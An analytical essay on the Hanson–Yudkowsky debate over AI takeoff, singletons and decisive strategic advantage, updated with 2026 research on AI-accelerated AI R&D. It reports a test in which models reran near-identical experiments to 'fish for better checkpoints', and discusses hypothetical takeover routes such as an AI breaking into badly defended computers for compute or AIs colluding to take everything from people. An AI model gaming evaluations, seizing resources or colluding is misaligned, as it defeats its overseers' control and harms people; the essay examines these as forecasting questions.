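Hanson thought that discussing technology in this way was dangerous. In "Total Tech Wars", he described a total war as one in which each side believes that the other wants complete victory, that surrender is unacceptable and that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Both sides then refuse to cooperate and devote everything to winning. Such a war is self-fulfilling, because it exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it.

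Hanson argued that any important technology can look like a reason for total war, since some people will gain more from it than others. He accepted that uploads would cause an unusually large disruption, and that a winning group that believed it was at war might use its breakthrough to gain overwhelming military power. But most economic competition happens under laws and property rights, and the winners rarely hurt others much by spending their gains. He wanted firms that made uploads to seek ordinary profits and depend on one another. He observed that governments have wasted a lot of money on technology races because they overestimated the value of being first.

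Yudkowsky objected that he would never use so inflammatory a phrase. He preferred "winner-take-all" for a technology that tends to give one party the option of dominating all the others, whether or not it uses that option. He thought this depended on how progress in the technology works, and he distinguished three cases:

- **Smooth:** nobody can dominate, even if everyone keeps their advances secret.
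- **Steep:** if everyone keeps secrets, one party pulls ahead through compound growth and can dominate. If they share, nobody can.
- **With cliffs:** even after everyone has shared their work, one more discovery can give somebody the option of taking over. Yudkowsky included technologies whose advances are hard to share, and ones where a party can leave the agreement, follow everyone else's published work and still win.

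He argued that a prediction of war can be self-fulfilling only in the steep case, where the result depends on whether people cooperate. He thought nanotechnology was probably steep but that AI had cliffs, for reasons he had so far only sketched. The upload race seems steep if everyone really does share, but a trick that someone kept secret could create cliffs.

Yudkowsky was right that believing in a decisive advantage can't create one if the technology improves smoothly, but countries may still go to war over an advantage that neither could have gained. Hanson similarly argued that even if new AIs can't easily take over the world, projects that announce plans for theirs to do so could provoke serious conflict. And if there really is a point at which a small lead becomes decisive, rivals who expect it have a reason to strike before anyone gets there.

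Two of Rendall's co-authors, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, make an argument close to Hanson's in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They think that racing changes what a rival believes it must do, and that holding back makes the rival substantially less likely to race. They tentatively conclude that racing is worthwhile only if the other side also races. Their argument fits Yudkowsky's steep case but doesn't resolve his worry about cliffs, where the next discovery might end both sides' restraint. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no sign that China was determined to race to superintelligence.

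### The dispute over singletons

Yudkowsky replied at greater length on 30 November in "Singletons Rule OK". The title uses Nick Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making entity at the highest level. A singleton could be a superintelligent AI that alone had nanotechnology, a federal world government with its own army, or a computer system that obeyed an 80% majority of the population. Yudkowsky stressed that a party that could become a singleton might choose not to, and that a singleton need not kill anyone or tell people how to live.

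He was more afraid of a future without one. If many independent groups could each attack the others, they would spend vast resources on defence and race to seize whatever was left. Nobody could stop the owner of a powerful computer from torturing the minds inside it. Even if no AI could improve itself fast enough to take over, he wanted lasting worldwide protection against these dangers, perhaps a constitution for uploads under majority control.

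Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind, but he worried about the war it might take to create one. He wrote that telling the world you are building an AI that will take it over sounds like a declaration of total war. Yudkowsky answered that this was not total war by Hanson's own definition, because his project had attacked nobody and he cooperated with the rest of the world every time he went to the supermarket. Hanson replied that an ant might reasonably feel that it was in a total war with a human who stepped on it, even if the human was hardly trying.

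They were closer on what to do if Yudkowsky was right about the technology. Hanson said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition on those assumptions, but he had not yet seen a reason to accept them. He wrote that Yudkowsky would need "a damn good additional argument" to show that AI was far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology.

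## Whether the argument carries over to AI

Yudkowsky had already sketched such an argument in a comment under "Total Nano Domination". He listed four reasons to expect AI races to be even less stable than races for nanotechnology:

- AI research can improve the thing that does the research, so gains should feed back harder and faster.
- Existing computers may be able to run far better AI than anyone knows how to write.
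- Progress depends more on insight, so one project may get further ahead of the others.
- AIs with different designs can't easily trade improvements.

Yudkowsky developed these points in several posts at the start of December. He argued that human brains have hardly changed in ten thousand years while technology has grown roughly exponentially, so it would be odd for growth to follow the same curve if steadily improving AIs did the research. He expected growth either to die out quickly, as EURISKO's improvements did, or to accelerate sharply, because anything smoother would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. But growth could also be smooth if research needs chips and AI can't make them arrive faster, since progress may then follow the supply of chips.

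Yudkowsky answered that kind of limit by pointing to unused hardware. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to finish the improvements it had planned. It then rents far more computers, or breaks into badly defended ones. Ten thousand times the computing power might make it only ten times faster, but that would still cut the fifty years to five, and every later improvement would run on the larger system. He guessed that a desktop computer from 1996 might be enough for a mind roughly as capable as a person's, though he admitted he had "no real numbers behind it".

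He also expected a sudden jump once an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. Hanson replied in 2010 by comparing minds to cities. A good city depends on getting many details right, so nobody expects a brilliant theorist to design one vastly better than New York, and Hanson thought minds improved gradually for the same reason. The comparison is weaker for AI because developers can train a new model from scratch in months, while nobody can rebuild New York to test a theory.

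### Trading improvements, and losing together

Yudkowsky explained the barriers to trade in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". In 2008 a programmer could get a database of chess games, but not the learned contents of another chess program. Even two copies of one program that learned about apples separately would store what they learned differently, and would need a common language to exchange it. He made an exception for AIs deliberately designed to share within one family. Very advanced AIs might also overcome the barriers, but he thought they could do AI research themselves by then, so a takeoff would already have begun. This is one reason he placed AI among the technologies with cliffs.

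The same post separately claims that people could lose even if many AIs shared everything and advanced together. Nobody can install a software improvement in a human brain. If AIs think thousands of times faster than people, none of them will spend what feels like a year explaining an idea to someone who will barely understand it. AIs with no regard for people could compromise among themselves and take everything.

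This second claim does not depend on how far ahead any one AI project is. People could profit from AI without upgrading their brains, for example by owning shares in the companies that use it, but this protects them only while the AIs respect property rights.

### Hanson's doubts

Three days before that post, Hanson had summarized Yudkowsky's position in "Stuck In Throat" and listed the parts he found hard to accept, above all the speed. An AI that doubled its abilities in an hour would grow far faster than earlier trends suggested, and faster than most AI researchers he had talked to expected. Hanson called this the key point, because everything else depended on the AI growing much faster than rivals could catch up or react.

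He accepted that an AI's basic design could affect how fast it improved, but doubted that people would soon find designs that made so much difference. He asked whether a single measure of "smarts" could describe very different AIs, whether an AI's creators could slow it down near human level to see what it wanted, and whether fast brain emulations could keep it under control. He agreed that if the premises were true, anyone who couldn't stop every other AI project should try to be first with an AI whose goals they really knew.

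### From a lead to domination

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as an advantage, technological or otherwise, large enough for its holder to "achieve complete world domination". A group that is ahead of its rivals may not have such an advantage, and may not use it if it does.

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It probably could not have used that lead to dominate the world, because at first it had few bombs, and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe. It also chose not to protect its monopoly by attacking the Soviet Union. Similarly, showing that one company or country is ahead in AI does not show that it could dominate the world or would choose to.

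Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that even gradual progress could produce a decisive strategic advantage, for much the same reason as in the upload race. If AI lets the world make ten years' progress in one, a country that is a year behind lacks ten years' worth of inventions. The main objection, which Sytsma (2026) summarizes in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, is that rivals imitate inventions, capital moves to where it earns most, and organizations are slow to exploit what they have. These forces have usually eroded technological leads, but they take time, so Kokotajlo's argument fails only if copying speeds up along with invention.

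### A model of two competing blocs

In a report that the research organization RAND published in February 2026, Sytsma tries to work out when a lead in AGI would fade and when it would grow. Sytsma models a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In the model, the gaps in quality and use, together with differences in ordinary capital, determine the gap in income.

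Each gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, can shrink or grow by itself. Sytsma calls the rate for the gap in AI quality λ. If λ is −0.3 and nothing else affects the gap, it halves about every 2.3 years because the follower catches up. If λ is 0.5, the gap doubles about every 1.4 years because better AI speeds up the leader's research. Zero is the threshold between shrinking and growing, like a k of 1 in Yudkowsky's chain of improvements.

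The leader can also pull away when λ is negative. In what Sytsma calls a flywheel, wider use of AI may produce data and experience that make the AI better, which leads to still wider use. β measures how strongly use improves quality, and ρ measures how strongly quality increases use. The gap grows if β × ρ is greater than the product of the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise fade. If both gaps would fade at 0.2 a year, equal values of β and ρ just above 0.2 would be enough. In another loop, higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use and raises income again.

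Sytsma ran 4,000 twenty-year simulations, with parameter values drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of three months to two years. The two sides converged in about 21% of them. In about 28%, the gap kept growing but remained small, with the leader's income averaging 1.3 times the follower's at the end. In the other 51%, the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower.

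These figures depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which gave about five-eighths of the runs a self-reinforcing lead in AI quality from the start. Roughly 78% of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only 5% or 6% of the rest. The model therefore gives little evidence of how likely economic domination is, but it shows a good deal about what domination depends on. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common, but about 20% of runs converged whether the head start was three months or two years.

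Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. Strong measures against the leader's research and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% of those with it. Earlier action worked better, which gives worried rivals another reason to act before they know how large the lead will become.

The model is about income, and Sytsma says explicitly that "decisive economic advantage" is not a claim about coercive power. The model leaves out alliances and assumes that AGI is reliable, stays under control and can replace all human labour. A country a hundred times richer than its rival could buy an enormous army, but the poorer one might still have nuclear missiles. Even the runs with self-reinforcing progress took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap, long enough for governments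 to respond in ways the model doesn't include.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Whether λ is positive depends mainly on how far AI can do its own research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method, unseen by either model, in which an AI learns from its own mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

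*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents spent six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In ordinary programming, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. In both research and programming, AI greatly speeds up some steps, but people still have to do or check the others.

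However, AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to do all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a wide range of uncertainty for this figure, from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

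Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from this figure. A model's abilities depend on both computing power and algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times faster to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes both thinking and experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computing power for experiments hasn't sped up, thinking must speed up by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest discoveries are made first. At that rate, Anthropic's researchers would do ten days' thinking in one day. Anthropic staff informally estimate a speed-up of about twelve times, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

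This is a modest version of Yudkowsky's uploads, and it suggests how much smaller his numbers might be. If the same square-root relation held at 10,000 times human speed, algorithms would improve only 100 times faster, and a one-day lead would be worth about a hundred days of ordinary progress instead of 27 years. That would still be a large gain from a single day. Nobody knows whether the relation holds so far beyond current experience.

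Cotra thinks the speed-up could compound quickly, and says a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He breaks the feedback into three steps: better AI does more research work, that work has to increase research as a whole, and the research has to produce better AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. The doubling also rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop extra work from helping much. But the shortage could still slow progress later, and he thinks the evidence on whether progress will keep accelerating "could go either way". If progress doesn't keep accelerating, full automation might make it two or three times faster without starting a runaway process.

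So far, measurements show the pace of progress doubling over about a year at one company, far slower than the hourly doublings that Hanson found incredible. At twice the old pace, a company gains an extra year of progress every year over a rival that hasn't sped up, but gains nothing on one that has sped up equally. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether rivals have sped up too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities of public models in AI research are getting harder to measure, and companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

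### How easily AI improvements spread

Yudkowsky's claim about barriers to trade has held up less well. In 2008 he saw AI projects with almost nothing in common. Today nearly all leading language models use variants of the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Some developers also release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the models. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading American models.

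Developers can also train one model on the outputs of another, a method called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek improved smaller models from Alibaba and Meta by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its reasoning model R1. Although other companies had designed the smaller models, nobody had to translate R1's internal representations, because the models learned from ordinary text.

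Yudkowsky was right that programmers can't easily move learned knowledge directly from one design to another. He also noted that as computers got cheaper, it would become easier to share data and repeat the learning. But he expected improvements to stay with the AI that made them, which is much less true now that they can be copied through text.

A rival may still need time to use an improvement after the idea leaks. In Epoch AI's test, newer models had apparently memorized the human method from their training data, but none matched its published score. Fable 5 also fell short of that score when Owen and Bye gave it the whole paper.

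Secrecy is now a larger obstacle than incompatible designs. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would have little reason to hide such information if competitors couldn't use it. This looks like Yudkowsky's steep case, in which groups stay level if they share but may otherwise draw apart. It gives little support to his view that AI has cliffs. A lead of some months is small at today's pace, but it would matter much more if research sped up tenfold and copying did not.

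The argument about unused hardware is harder to judge. Leading developers already train and run their models in enormous data centres, so an AI couldn't easily get ten thousand times more computing power by renting a bigger cluster. But if Yudkowsky was anywhere near right about the desktop computer, existing chips could do far more with better algorithms. A company that found such algorithms would already have the hardware to run them, and so would every rival that learned how they worked.

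### What the debaters got wrong

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to their disagreement in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. After three days of practice without human games, it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for his side, because a fairly simple design had played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go. Hanson replied that simple, general tools had often beaten people at particular tasks without revealing much about general intelligence. Go was an especially favourable case, since a computer can play millions of games without waiting for anything in the outside world.

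In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than he had described to Hanson. He took this as a warning that reality could be more extreme than his arguments required. He also separated two claims that were often conflated in the 2008 debate: AI might improve greatly just from more computing power and training, and a capable enough AI could then improve itself to superintelligence.

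Hanson made a mistake of his own about where AI's knowledge would come from. In 2008 he defended Cyc, Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and expected serious AI projects to import its contents if knowing a lot was as important as Lenat thought. Yudkowsky called Cyc hopeless. Language models instead learned from huge amounts of ordinary text. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, but the way language models learned also supports Hanson's suspicion that an AI would need to know a great deal.

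"Permitted Possibilities and Locality" contains predictions specific enough to check. Yudkowsky doubted that AI would arrive as a collection of specialists, each with human common sense in only one field, and today's leading models are generalists. He also thought it unlikely that programmers would push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, using huge amounts of hardware, while the AI contributed little to its own improvement. He said such an outcome would count against him to some degree, and it is close to what happened. But he ruled out a smooth rise continuing past the level of a very smart person without an intelligence explosion, and AI has only recently become good enough to test that.
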